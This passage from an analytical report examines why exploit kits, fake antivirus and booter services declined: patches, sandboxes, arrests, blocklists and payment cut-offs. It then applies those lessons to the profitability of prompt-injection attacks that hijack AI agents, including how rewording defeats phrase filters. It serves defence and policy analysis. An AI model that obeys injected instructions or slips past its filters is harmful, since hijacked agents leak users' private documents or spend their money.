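| Net income per hijack | $100,000 | $5 million |

The number of attacks each agent reads has the widest range, but it depends on the other inputs, because criminals will plant more attacks if the first ones make money. At $12.50 per thousand agents, writing comments by hand is hardly worth the trouble, but at $100 a criminal could afford to pay people to do it.

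The income per hijack is therefore the most important input and the least certain. Nobody has documented what a criminal earns from a hijacked consumer agent, and the true average could be below ten cents. The agent share will probably rise whatever criminals do, and they can raise the success rate by spending a little on tuning, but they can't yet buy a reliable way to collect the money. If one group found a method that earned $5 per hijack and others could copy it, attacks could increase quickly even if agents became no easier to hijack.

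## Why did exploit kits decline?

Criminal profits can also disappear quickly. The security company Trend Micro counted 27 million exploit-kit attacks in 2015 and 8.8 million in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically* (2017). Proofpoint's *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?* puts activity in the first quarter of 2017 at about a tenth of its level in early 2016. Russian police had arrested the gang behind the leading kit, and browsers had become much harder to attack, but it isn't obvious which mattered more.

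### From Blackhole to Rig

| Period | Leading kit | How it lost the lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 to October 2013 | Blackhole | Police arrested its alleged author |
| Late 2013 and 2014 | No lasting leader | Several kits competed |
| 2015 to June 2016 | Angler | It vanished around the time of the Russian arrests |
| June to September 2016 | Neutrino | Its operators stopped serving most customers |
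| Late 2016 to spring 2017 | Rig | Two large groups of users left |

Police in Russia arrested Blackhole's alleged author, known as Paunch, in autumn 2013. The kit's exploits then stopped receiving updates, and the service that disguised them from security software went offline. Cisco Talos last saw Blackhole in large numbers on 9 October, after which its use fell almost to zero. Blackhole's customers all lost the kit at once because they relied on one supplier.

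Blackhole already faced strong competition. Paganini's *Blackhole author arrested. The impact on the underground market* reports that the security company Sophos had seen Blackhole's market share fall since early 2012. Trend Micro's *Exploit Kit* lists 28 kits for 2013, half of them new that year. Only three new ones appeared in 2014, two in 2015 and none in the first half of 2016, when seven kits were left.

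Other kits replaced Blackhole, but not at once. Cisco reported that the number of active kits fell by 87% after the arrest, and it still saw no clear leader in mid-2014. Trend Micro's list shrank much less, from 28 kits to 16, so Cisco was probably counting copies in use rather than brands.

Angler, the eventual successor, began as a private tool that a gang called Lurk built to infect computers at Russian companies and banks. The gang allegedly stole more than $45 million from them. Kaspersky's *Angler by Lurk* (2016) suggests that Lurk started renting Angler out in 2013 partly because new safeguards in online-banking software had made these thefts harder, while it still had staff and servers to pay for. Safeguards that protected Russian companies may therefore have led Lurk to supply criminals elsewhere with a better exploit kit.

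By 2015 Angler accounted for about 60% of kit activity. In the first five months of 2016 it infected around 100,000 computers a month, according to a Microsoft review that the security site Vulners reproduces. When Cisco estimated Angler's income, it assumed more than five times as many infections in one month of 2015, for a single group of users. Microsoft can't see every computer and the periods differ, but the gap is another reason to think Cisco's estimate was too high.

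Biasini, a researcher at Cisco Talos, reported that Angler disappeared within a week of the Lurk arrests in 2016. Most of the large operations that had sent it visitors moved to Neutrino or Rig. Nuclear, another major kit, had also closed, shortly after two security companies published research on it. Neutrino left the open market in September. Proofpoint's *Where have all exploit kits gone* links Neutrino's exit to an operation by Cisco and the domain company GoDaddy against advertising campaigns that spread the kit.

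Rig then led a much smaller market. According to Unit 42's *Decline in Rig Exploit Kit*, most of Rig's decline in 2017 followed the departure of two groups of attackers. One vanished at the end of March, and Rig's activity dropped by about half. The other, known as EITest, switched to technical-support scams in late April, and activity halved again in May. These two customers had apparently supplied about three quarters of Rig's business. Sundown, which Recorded Future's *New Kit, Same Player* had described as a rising star, didn't fill the gap. By June 2017, Rig and an older kit, Magnitude, were the only ones Unit 42 still saw almost daily.

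### Faster updates

A kit's income depended on how slowly people installed patches. Microsoft's review lists five major exploits that kits used in 2016. One appeared in a kit five days before its patch, one on the same day, and the other three eight, nine and 65 days after.

Automatic updates reduce the value of such an exploit in two ways: fewer computers are still vulnerable when the kit adds it, and those that remain don't stay vulnerable for long. If N·e^(−λt) computers are vulnerable t days after the patch and the kit adds the exploit after d days, then the number of vulnerable computers, added up over all the days that follow, is

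N·e^(−λd) ÷ λ.

Suppose half of the remaining unpatched computers receive the patch every 30 days, and the kit adds the exploit nine days after the patch is released. If automatic updates shorten the 30 days to seven, the total time that computers are exposed to the kit falls by 88%, although patching is only about four times as fast. The figures are illustrative, but they show why a moderate improvement in patching could badly hurt a kit that was slow to add exploits.

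Proofpoint notes that many kits worked better in regions where software piracy was common, because unlicensed copies of Windows didn't get regular updates. If installs in those regions also sold for less than a cent each, as they did in parts of Asia in 2011, the remaining victims were worth much less than the ones the kits had lost.

### The loss of Java and Flash

In 2013, Java exploits made up between 84.6% and 98.5% of kit-related detections each month, according to Microsoft's *Internet Explorer begins blocking out-of-date ActiveX controls*. Software makers restricted Java in stages. Oracle tightened Java's default security settings in January 2013, and a year later Java began requiring programs in web pages to be digitally signed. In September 2014, Internet Explorer started blocking outdated versions of Java, using a list that Microsoft could update centrally. Users could override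 the block, but an old exploit could no longer run without their noticing.

In September 2015, Microsoft reports, Chrome dropped the plug-in system that many Java programs needed, and Microsoft's new browser, Edge, never supported Java. By the end of that year, Java had fallen to negligible levels among the threats that Microsoft (2016) detected on malicious pages. The criminal market had already reacted. Allodi found that the number of new Java exploits on the Russian forum RuMarket fell sharply after 2013.

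The first round of plug-in blocking moved attackers to Flash but left the kit trade intact. Flash's share of the objects Microsoft detected on malicious pages peaked at 99.2% in autumn 2015. When Flash became harder to exploit, attackers had no third plug-in with nearly as many users to switch to. Websites were abandoning Flash, and people were moving to Chrome, against which the kits were largely ineffective. By May 2017, Edge and the latest version of Internet Explorer together had only 19% of the desktop market.

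### Sandboxes and the cost of exploits

A sandbox confines the part of a browser that processes web pages. An attacker who takes control of that part needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox and install a program on the computer. Two exploits cost more than one, and the combination fails as soon as either flaw is patched. If each flaw would last 30 days on average and the patches arrive independently at random times, the pair lasts 15 days on average.

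Microsoft saw no exploit kit attack its Edge browser in 2016. Edge runs in a sandbox by default, but the lack of attacks is weak evidence that the sandbox was the reason, since Edge also updated itself automatically and had few users. The effect of Adobe's protections for Flash is easier to see. Attackers used one Flash exploit that year before Adobe had patched the flaw, but it failed against the latest version because Adobe had already strengthened Flash's defenses.

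Kit authors had been willing to pay a lot for new exploits. Krebs on Security (2013) reports that Paunch bought them for a second kit, Cool, which rented for $10,000 a month. Paunch's broker announced a budget of $100,000, then $200,000, and $450,000 after Paunch's arrest. These budgets were advertised to criminals and don't show how much was actually spent. Recovering $100,000 would have taken ten monthly rentals of Cool, or 200 of Blackhole at $500.

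By 2016, exploit kits had far fewer flaws to exploit. Trend Micro's *TrendLabs 2016 Security Roundup* counts five that kits used that year, down from 17 in 2015, with Flash accounting for the whole decrease. In IT-Online's *Welcome to the era of exploits* (2017), Kaspersky's researchers say that faster fixes had made an effective kit far more expensive to develop and keep profitable.

Prices on RuMarket only partly support this. Kit rents there were falling, and the price of exploits sold separately showed no statistically significant rise. But the most expensive kit in Allodi's sample cost $2,000, whereas Loeb (2016) reports that Neutrino's rent doubled from $3,500 to $7,000 a month when Angler disappeared. The market may have split into cheap kits with old exploits and a few expensive ones that still worked well.

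A higher rent raises the success rate a customer needs. With a million visits a month at $3 per thousand, the break-even rate is

(price of a thousand visits + rent per thousand visits) ÷ income from a thousand infections.

| Use of the infected computers | Income per thousand | Break-even rate at Blackhole's $500 rent | Break-even rate at Neutrino's $7,000 rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling American or British installs | $100–180 | 1.9–3.5% | 5.6–10% |
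| Ransomware, at a tenth of Cisco's estimate | $540 | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Ransomware, at Cisco's estimate | $5,400 | 0.06% | 0.2% |

The install prices are from 2011, so the first row is only a rough guide. Even so, a criminal who sold cheap installs would have had to stop using exploit kits long before a ransomware gang did. This fits Trend Micro's roundup, which lists two ransomware families delivered by Rig in 2015 and seven in 2016.

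The table also casts doubt on the idea that kits became unprofitable. If ransomware earned anything like Cisco's estimate, a gang could have rented Neutrino and made money even with one infection per 500 visits. Such gangs probably stopped using kits because other methods paid better.

### Arrests or technical change?

Neutrino's operators doubled their price when Angler vanished, which suggests that plenty of customers still wanted a kit and had lost their main supplier. If kits had suddenly become less useful, customers should have been willing to pay less for them. The price increase therefore points to the arrests as the main cause of the disruption in June 2016.

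Some of the decline came earlier. Proofpoint found that by May, kit activity had fallen 94% from its January high. SecurityWeek reports that Angler had been declining steadily since early April, and Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* shows that on 11 May Neutrino was spreading a ransomware family previously seen only with Angler. Microsoft's figure of about 100,000 Angler infections a month through May doesn't suggest such a steep early fall, perhaps because the companies protect different customers and Proofpoint's comparison starts from a peak. Angler's operators may have cut back early because they suspected an investigation.

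The arrests explain less well why the trade didn't recover. After Blackhole, criminals had many other kits, and kit authors could replace Java exploits with Flash exploits. They also got some exploits for free, such as those Angler added after they leaked from Hacking Team, a company that sold spyware to governments. Proofpoint considers 2015 the recent peak of kit activity because new exploits kept appearing soon after a patch was released, or even before. In late 2016, anyone who wanted to replace Angler had far fewer flaws to exploit and a shrinking number of vulnerable browsers to target. By 12 May 2017, every flaw that the major kits exploited had been patched for at least a year.

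The behaviour of Rig's customers supports this explanation. EITest stopped using Rig while it was still available, so it must have had another reason to leave. According to Unit 42, technical-support scams were apparently more lucrative.

Necurs, a large botnet that sent malicious email, went offline at about the same time as Angler but returned after around three weeks. Email attachments depend on people opening them, so the changes to browsers had done little to reduce the profits from sending them. The comparison with Angler is rough, though, because the police may have arrested the people who ran Angler but not those who ran Necurs. Biasini found domains registered under the same email address in the infrastructure of Lurk, Angler and Necurs, but couldn't establish that one group ran them all.

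The available data can't fully separate the causes, partly because one may have produced the other. The people who disappeared in 2016 were among those who found or bought new exploits, so the arrests may have contributed to the fall from 17 flaws to five, which may in turn have kept a successor from emerging. Kaspersky's researchers mention the loss of these kits as a possible reason for the drop. Security companies also count only the attacks they detect. Neutrino and some other kits went private, so part of the apparent decline could reflect attacks becoming more selective and harder to detect.

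Most plausibly, the arrests caused much of the sudden drop and technical change prevented a recovery. Without the arrests, Angler would probably have lasted longer, but it probably could not have kept infecting people at its 2015 rate without a new supply of software flaws.

### From exploiting browsers to deceiving people

Many attackers kept their websites, visitors and malware and changed only the method of infection. Unit 42 describes web addresses that led to an exploit kit on one day and a fake Flash installer on another, both delivering the same malware. Other pages claimed the visitor's browser lacked a font and offered a malicious download to fix it. The visitor now had to open the file, which presumably lowered the success rate, but the attacker no longer needed a working exploit or a vulnerable browser.

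Email threats grew much more. Trend Micro blocked 44 billion of them in 2015 and 75 billion in 2016, and about two thirds of the 2016 total came in the second half of the year, after Angler had disappeared. Over the same two years, the number of malicious web addresses it blocked fell from 2.6 billion to 1.7 billion. According to Microsoft's review, Locky, a ransomware family that Neutrino had helped spread, relied more on spam as Neutrino declined. The timing suggests that criminals moved from exploit kits to email, but Necurs's return also increased the amount of spam, and ransomware gangs might have expanded their use of email anyway.

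In 2018, Trend Micro's *Caught in the Net* still described criminals as turning from kits to social engineering, and gave the growing variety of devices and operating systems as one reason. Social engineering can work regardless of what software the victim uses.

In one successful variety, ClickFix, a page uses a fake error or security check to trick visitors into running a command on their own computer. ClickFix accounted for 47% of the break-ins that Microsoft's Defender Experts team handled in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). Those cases all reached one company's specialists, so the share among all infections could be quite different.

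ClickFix has revived much of the old division of labour. The Hacker News' *100+ Compromised Websites Use Fake Cloudflare Checks to Deliver LunexStealer* (2026) describes attackers breaking into legitimate websites and using them against visitors from search engines, much as drive-by attackers did. The lures also come in kits. Helme's *Inside a ClickFix Malware Kit* (2026) examines one whose code includes setup instructions for the customer, written as comments in Russian. Kit developers no longer have to find browser flaws, so browser patches do little to make their product obsolete.

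### Did criminals earn less?

Nobody measured total criminal income before and after the kits declined, but the largest related business didn't shrink. Ransomware brought in roughly $1 billion in 2016, according to Trend Micro (2017), the same year kit attacks fell by two thirds. Even Cisco's generous estimate for ransomware spread through Angler, $60 million a year, is 6% of that. Losing Angler could have been a disaster for some gangs while hardly affecting total criminal income.

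Some of the money came from larger victims. Trend Micro's roundup lists payments of $28,000 by an American county office and $23,000 by a British company. At the average demand of $300 that Cisco assumed for Angler's victims, matching the county's payment would take about 93 people. Companies deceived by emails impersonating executives or suppliers lost an average of $140,000. A criminal who could collect sums like these had little reason to pay for millions of web visits.

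Criminals might have earned more if kits had remained effective, so the change in browsers could have prevented some losses even if total losses didn't fall. Someone with an updated browser in 2017 was also much less likely to be infected just by opening a page, and a scam that needs the victim's help gives the victim a chance to refuse.

### Drive-by attacks in 2026

Drive-by attacks still exist, and espionage groups carry out some of the most advanced. *BlueMoon Exploit Kit Chains Recent Chrome, Windows Zero-Days* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several such groups have used a kit that combines Chrome and Windows flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed. *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes attacks on phones through compromised websites and a visitor-tracking service. Spies can afford expensive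 exploits because they don't need to recover the cost from ordinary victims.

Criminals have returned to drive-by downloads where they could get the exploits cheaply. Researchers disclosed DarkSword, a kit that combines several iPhone flaws, in March 2026, and a newer version appeared on a public code-sharing site within a week. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one infection that began when an advert loaded while the phone's owner was scrolling. The researchers believe the attackers wanted to steal cryptocurrency, which could earn them far more per victim than the few cents a day from click fraud.

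The business of selling web traffic has also survived. An operation called DeadTag bought expired domains from which other websites still loaded code, then sold traffic from those sites to attackers. The sites received an estimated 135 million visits a month, about ten times the number in Cisco's calculation for the Angler group in July 2015. But DeadTag redirected only some visitors, and the DarkSword attack worked only on iPhones running one of several older versions of iOS.

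Nobody has reported how many phones these campaigns infected. The security company iVerify found signs of spyware in nearly one in 900 scans of consumers' iPhones, but people who scan their phones may already suspect a problem, and not all spyware arrives through a web page. The leak removed most of the development cost, so these attacks could be profitable even with few victims. They should become less profitable as people update their phones, unless another set of working exploits leaks.

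## What did blocklists, takedowns and payment cut-offs do to attackers' costs?

While patches made exploits less useful, defenders also targeted the rest of the drive-by business. Google put malicious pages on a blocklist, a list of addresses that browsers will not open. Researchers asked hosting companies to disconnect exploit servers, and card networks pressed banks to stop handling criminals' sales. An attacker could replace a blocked domain or a disconnected server for a few dollars, but replacing a bank took weeks, and losing one could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

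### Blocklists

Grier and colleagues compared when Google's Safe Browsing service listed exploit domains with when those domains had their first and last address lookups. Google had listed only 22% of the exploit domains in their study. These were mostly longer-lived, with a median life of two days, compared with 2.5 hours for exploit domains in general. The median listed domain had visitors for 17 hours before Google listed it and for another 11 hours afterwards.

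If visitors arrived at a steady rate and every browser used the list, listing would have prevented about 40% of the visits to such a domain. The blocklist had no direct effect on the 78% of domains that Google never listed. It may still have led attackers to use them for less time, because an attacker who expects a listing within a day has good reason to abandon each domain after a few hours.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) estimates that a criminal could replace a suspended domain within minutes for a few dollars. *Driving in the Cloud* (Nappa, Rafique and Caballero) reports a higher price for Blackhole's customers. The kit's author charged them $20 for each change of domain, unless they had bought a more expensive licence that covered several.

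Grier and colleagues recommend looking for the compromised sites that send visitors to exploit domains. A blocklist entry for one of these sites keeps working when the attacker changes the exploit domain. The compromised sites had a median life of 44 days, and an attacker who replaced the exploit domain every 2.5 hours would use more than 400 domains in that time. This figure overstates the advantage of blocking the compromised site, since the 44 days include any time before the attacker broke into it. Compromised sites also help defenders find new exploit domains. The researchers knew about the unlisted 78% of exploit domains only because someone had already identified pages that led to them.

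Unlike blocking an exploit domain, blocking a feeding site usually harms an innocent owner, who loses visitors until they have cleaned up the site.

Antivirus signatures are a kind of blocklist for files, and attackers responded to them in the same way. In 2010, criminals who bought installs repacked their malware every 11 days on average. Nappa and colleagues found that by 2012 attackers were repacking each malware family on exploit servers an average of 5.4 times a day, excluding malware kits and affiliate programmes. The 2010 and 2012 figures come from malware collected in different places, so the real increase may be somewhat smaller. Software could repack malware automatically, so repacking probably added little to the cost of each infection.

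### Disconnecting exploit servers

Nappa and colleagues tracked 488 exploit servers for 11 months from March 2012, trying to download malware from each one about once an hour. The median server lasted 16 hours, more than six times as long as the median exploit domain, so attackers could often keep a server when they changed its domain. Although 60% of the servers were gone within a day, 10% lasted more than a week and a few survived up to two and a half months.

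The researchers then grouped servers that shared a domain, similar page addresses or the same malware, assuming one organisation ran each group. A third of the groups used several servers, 6.2 on average, but only about 1.2 on any one day. The attackers evidently replaced servers as they went offline. The median multi-server group operated for 5.5 days, and some continued for months.

Cloud hosting made servers easy to replace. At least 60% of the servers belonged to cloud hosting companies, which rented out virtual servers for as little as $10 a month. Some companies charged by the day, so an attacker whose server was shut down might lose less than a dollar.

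The next table shows the estimated cost of replacing domains and servers for an operator who buys a million visits a month and infects 100,000 computers. The estimate assumes the operator uses one domain and one server at a time, and that each lasts for the median lifetime of its kind.

| What the operator replaces | Replacements a month | Price of each | Cost per thousand infections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
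| Domain, bought separately | 288 | $3 | $8.64 |
| Domain, changed through Blackhole | 288 | $20 | $57.60 |
| Server, billed by the day | 45 | $1 | $0.45 |
| Server, with a month's rent lost | 45 | $10 | $4.50 |

At 2011 American and British install prices, an operator had roughly $67 to $174 left per thousand infections after paying for visitors. Domains at $3 and servers at $1 would have taken 5–14% of that. In the worst case, Blackhole's $20 fee would have taken most of the remaining money, so a large customer had good reason to pay for the licence that covered several domains.

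To find out how quickly hosting companies acted on complaints, Nappa and colleagues reported 19 servers that had been running for at least a day and received seven replies. One company disconnected the server immediately. Another passed the report to its customer and acted only after a second complaint. A third told the researchers that a Dutch code of conduct required them to contact the customer and wait five days. The researchers found no such waiting period in the code.

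The reported servers stayed online for another 4.3 days on average, or 3.0 days when the company replied and 5.1 when it didn't. Companies that answer their email may also be quicker to disconnect criminals, so the difference doesn't show that replies led to faster action. The study didn't follow a similar group of unreported servers, so the reports may have had no effect.

*Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* describes abuse reporting as a system that produces voluntary action, and examines companies' incentives to respond. A hosting company that acts on a report uses staff time and may lose a paying customer.

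Taking down a whole botnet does more damage than disconnecting one server, but the owner may be able to buy a new one. Caballero and colleagues point out that installs cost pennies, cheap enough for criminals to rebuild from scratch after a large takedown. In 2011, installs on 100,000 American computers would have cost $10,000 to $18,000, and the same number in the cheapest regions less than $1,000.

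A takedown hurts criminals most when they can't restart quickly, because the lost income can exceed the cost of replacing the infected computers. ZeroAccess earned its owners at most $70,000 a day from about 1.9 million computers. Replacing them all at the price of infected American computers would have cost $190,000 to $342,000, if anyone could supply so many. If rebuilding took two weeks, the owners would also have lost up to $980,000 in income.

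### Closing merchant accounts

To accept card payments from the public, a criminal needs a merchant account from a bank. Banks and payment companies may have to cover chargebacks, so they charge risky sellers more, sometimes over 10% of each sale, while an ordinary shop might pay less than 2%. They also commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days.

Before *Priceless*, some of the same researchers had bought goods advertised in spam and traced which banks received the money. The spam mostly advertised medicines, counterfeit software and imitation luxury goods, and just three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95% of it. Spammers could choose from a huge number of hosting companies, but few banks wanted them as customers.

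Owners of the copied brands began using this weakness in 2011. They would buy something from a suspicious website and complain to the card network, which identified the seller's bank. The bank then had to act or face fines. Krebs on Security (2012) quotes the manager of an online pharmacy programme, who said that from November 2011 Visa imposed fines of $25,000 for every domain that used certain drug brands.

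McCoy and colleagues measured the effect of these complaints. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 sellers of counterfeit software, and 429 of the orders went through. Using information on which accounts brand owners had complained about and when, they found that in all but a handful of cases the seller stopped using the account within 30 days of a complaint.

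Sellers stop using accounts for reasons other than complaints, such as too many chargebacks. So the researchers compared what happened after sellers lost or abandoned accounts that had drawn a complaint and accounts that had not.

| Result of the next purchases from the same seller | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
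| Payment through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No successful payment | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually forced sellers to change banks, but most found another one. The share that could no longer take payments was only slightly higher among sellers with a complaint than among those without. The difference was larger for software sellers, where six of 16 accounts with a complaint could no longer take payments, compared with eight of 44 without, although these numbers are small.

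Changing banks was expensive because the old bank could keep the money it had held back. A seller with monthly sales of $1 million could lose $300,000 to $600,000. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, wrote in a comment on the Krebs on Security article that pharmacy programmes kept only 10–20% of their sales as net revenue. At that rate, the loss would equal six weeks to six months of net revenue. Savage added that affiliates leave a programme that can't process payments reliably, and that the top 10% of affiliates bring in 75–85% of the revenue.

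The campaign against counterfeit software worked best because one software maker went after every seller and then after each new account. By late November 2011, affiliate programmes were closing. One member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era" (sellers called this software "OEM"), and a week later reported that all the programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues found that at least two had survived. They gave up some sales by removing the company's products from their sites, but they kept their banks because the company no longer had grounds to complain.

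Online pharmacies adapted too, but they also lost business. Some asked new customers for identity documents to keep out investigators, and one affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders then went through. Other pharmacies replaced brand names with generic drug names that customers might not recognise. They also registered drug sales under false categories, such as cosmetics or groceries. About 10% of pharmacy transactions carried the wrong category in 2010, and nearly 70% did by the summer of 2012. Using the wrong category carries heavy penalties, and many banks close a pharmacy's account as soon as they find out.

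Investigators initially had a large cost advantage, since a purchase for a few tens of dollars could end an account that took weeks to replace. That advantage shrank as sellers learned to recognise investigators. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes payment companies that built systems to reject test purchases while accepting real customers, and shared lists of suspected investigators with one another. To keep getting accounts closed, investigators therefore need a steady supply of new names, cards and addresses.

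### The fall of fake antivirus software

All three of the fake antivirus firms that Stone-Gross and colleagues studied took card payments through ChronoPay. Some smaller payment companies knew what the firms were selling and helped them anyway. They could charge nearly 15% per transaction, and some moved a firm's sales to a different merchant account every 30 to 45 days so that no single account attracted too many complaints. Even so, the largest firm's main payment company froze the firm's account for about a month in March 2009 because of chargebacks.

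Krebs on Security's *Fake Antivirus Industry Down, But Not Out* (2011) gives figures from McCoy that show why payments mattered. An affiliate could buy a thousand installs for $75. About one victim in 50 paid, and the affiliate earned at least $25 from each sale. At $25 a sale, the 20 sales brought in $500. If blocklists and takedowns had doubled the price of an install, the affiliate would still have made $350. The price would have had to rise almost sevenfold to make the business unprofitable. With installs still at their original price, payment problems that stopped 18 of the 20 sales would also have made it unprofitable.

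In June 2011, police in several countries acted against fake antivirus sellers, and on 23 June Russian police arrested ChronoPay's co-founder, Pavel Vrublevsky. On 2 July, BestAV, one of the larger networks, told its affiliates that large sums were stuck in banks or with payment companies, and that it couldn't pay them in full or on time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake AV software is fading in profit and frequency says researcher* quotes the message.

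The attacks then fell sharply. The security company Enigma Software had seen 60% fewer new incidents by mid-August, according to eWeek's *Fake Antivirus Declines After June Raids Shut Down Credit Card Payments* (2011). Kaspersky's count of attempted infections fell 82%, from about 55,000 a day in June to about 10,000 a day in October, according to l33tdawg's *Rogue anti-virus becomes passé* (2011). By then the decline had lasted about four months.

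Payment problems probably explain part of the fall, since BestAV blamed missing money in its message. But police raids at the same time may also have frightened some sellers into stopping. Other criminals, including the owners of ZeroAccess, had moved away from fake antivirus software before June.

Some of the people who left the business probably carried on with other crimes. Krebs on Security (2011) predicted in August that distributors who couldn't get paid for fake antivirus software would find another way to make money. They still had infected computers and a way to infect more. By October, Kaspersky had found a new fake antivirus family with its own affiliate programme.

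### Police action against attack-for-hire services

Better statistics on police action exist for a different crime, the sale of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with internet traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for a few tens of dollars a month. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack measurements to test whether the number of attacks changed after police action and other disruptions.

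Taking down a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, and well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Broader disruption reduced attacks for longer. Attacks were lower for 13 weeks after HackForums closed the section where booters advertised. In December 2018, an FBI operation combined arrests with the takedown of several booters, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

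Cutting attacks by a third for ten weeks prevents a little over three weeks' worth of attacks, or about 6% of a year's total. If police could repeat the operation every ten weeks with the same result, they would prevent a third of the year's attacks, but each operation takes a lot of preparation. Booters need to be easy for casual customers to find, so losing a forum or website probably hurts them more than it would hurt a supplier who deals with a few trusted criminals.

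### Which interventions have the best evidence?

The table starts with the intervention whose effect on attackers is best documented.

| Intervention | Cost or income affected | Size of the effect | Duration | Main weakness of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints about merchant accounts | Sales, and money held by the bank | Loss of nearly every account, and closure of most software programmes | Weeks to find a new bank, with no long-term measurement | Brand owners chose whom to complain about |
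| Police action against many booters | Number of attacks sold | About a third | At least ten weeks | A different crime, and no data on sellers' income |
| Arrests and payment problems in fake antivirus | Sales | 60–82% fewer detections | About four months | Several causes at once |
| Blocklists | Domains and lost visits | Perhaps $9 per thousand infections | Hours for each domain | No measurement of attackers' spending |
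| Abuse reports | Servers | Probably less than $5 per thousand infections | Less than a day for a typical server | Only 19 reports and no comparison group |

Complaints about merchant accounts come first because researchers could link a complaint to a specific account, compare what happened to that account with what happened to others, and check the result against what sellers told their affiliates. The booter study has far more data, but it measures attacks rather than money.

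Blocklists rank low because nobody could observe the same attackers operating without them. They protected people even if they cost attackers little, since one domain could otherwise have served exploits to visitors for months. A criminal who had to change domains every few hours may also have spent more on labour than on the domains.

### Payment pressure after Bitcoin

Most of this evidence comes from 2012 or earlier, when few people had cryptocurrency. If criminals can now ask to be paid in it, closing their merchant accounts may no longer achieve much.

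McCoy and colleagues describe how sellers who lost their accounts tried other payment methods. Pharmacies turned to Western Union and bank transfers, and software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success. Savage wrote that sales fell about tenfold without cards because American customers wouldn't use unfamiliar methods. For the fake antivirus affiliate, a tenfold fall would have cut income from $500 to $50 per thousand installs, less than the $75 the installs cost.

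Savage made exceptions for frightened customers, such as ransomware victims, and for customers who badly want the product, such as people seeking strong painkillers. Ransomware paid in Bitcoin later grew, which fits the first exception but doesn't mean that cryptocurrency made scams that rely on an ordinary purchase viable again.

More people can pay in cryptocurrency now, so the loss of sales is probably less than tenfold. The tenfold fall also came from people's reluctance to learn a new way to pay. A hijacked agent that already has access to a cryptocurrency wallet could pay without a person having to learn how.

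## Which defences would make attacks on agents unprofitable?

Most of the measures that reduced profits from drive-by attacks have rough counterparts for agents. The table shows which terms in the attacker's monthly profit, E(a·s·v − c) − F, each measure would change.

| Measure against drive-by attacks | Counterpart for agents | Effect on the attacker | Where attackers might go instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
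| Faster patches | Updates to a hosted model and its filters | Lower success rate (s), and higher fixed costs (F) because attacks need replacing | Agents that people run on their own computers |
| Browser sandboxes | Fewer permissions, and user approval for important actions | Lower success rate and income per hijack (v) | Actions the agent may still take |
| Closing merchant accounts | Spending limits, delayed payouts and refunds | Lower income per hijack | Cryptocurrency, stolen data and biased recommendations |
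| Blocklists and ad review | Screening of pages, ads and add-ons | Fewer exposures (E), at a higher cost each (c) | Email and calendar invitations |
| Server takedowns | Detection across many users' sessions | Higher fixed costs, because each attack works for less time | Smaller campaigns, or scams aimed at people |

### Halving the success rate or halving the income

A defence that halves the success rate reduces the attacker's profit as much as one that halves the income per hijack, because the formula multiplies the two. Suppose an attacker pays $150 for a tool and reaches a million readers a month, 5% of whom are agents. If the attacker hijacks 1% of those agents and earns $10 from each, the monthly income before paying for the tool is $5,000. Halving either the success rate or the income per hijack would reduce that to $2,500.

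| | Hijacks | Income | Profit if visits cost $3 per thousand | Profit if exposures are free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new defence | 500 | $5,000 | $1,850 | $4,850 |
| Success rate halved | 250 | $2,500 | −$650 | $2,350 |
| Income per hijack halved | 500 | $2,500 | −$650 | $2,350 |
| Both halved | 250 | $1,250 | −$1,900 | $1,100 |

Either change would make attacks unprofitable for an attacker who buys visits. An attacker who posts free comments would still make a profit after both changes, and would start to lose money only if income fell by 97%.

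Attackers may be able to reverse a drop in their success rate more easily than a drop in their income per hijack. Tuning a new attack can cost around $100, which would pay for itself if it recovered just 4% of the lost $2,500. Restoring the income per hijack may require a new bank, which took sellers of counterfeit goods weeks to find. Cuts in income per hijack therefore probably last longer. However, if the attacks continue, a lower success rate protects more people, including those whose agents would have leaked private documents, which a refund can't undo.

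### Updates to the model and its filters

A company that hosts an agent can change the rules around the model as well as the model itself. Google keeps some of its agents' rules in a central system. These rules determine, for example, which actions need the user's confirmation and which tools an agent may use one after another, and staff can change them faster than they can retrain a model. Google also generates variants of each new attack and trains on them, so that the model learns to resist more than the original wording. OpenAI can do something similar with attacks it observes on its users.

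Frequent changes that break existing attacks raise the attacker's fixed costs. If each replacement attack costs $100, the attacker spends $100 a month on monthly replacements, about $429 on weekly ones and $3,000 on daily ones. Suppose the attacker reaches 300,000 agents a month for free, hijacks 1% of them and earns $1.25 from each hijacked agent. The income of $3,750 would cover even daily replacements. If each new attack worked on only 0.5% of agents, daily replacements would cause a loss of $1,125 a month, but weekly ones would still leave a profit of about $1,446. These figures exclude the attacker's own time.

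Attackers can easily get around some updates. Google can block a particular attack at once with a simple pattern match, but David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Such a filter is more like an antivirus signature than a software patch, and criminals defeated signatures by repacking their malware several times a day.

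OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Google says it isn't a problem a company can solve once and move on from. David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Attackers had known about SQL injection since the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. The attacks became rare after a decade of breaches led to better default settings.

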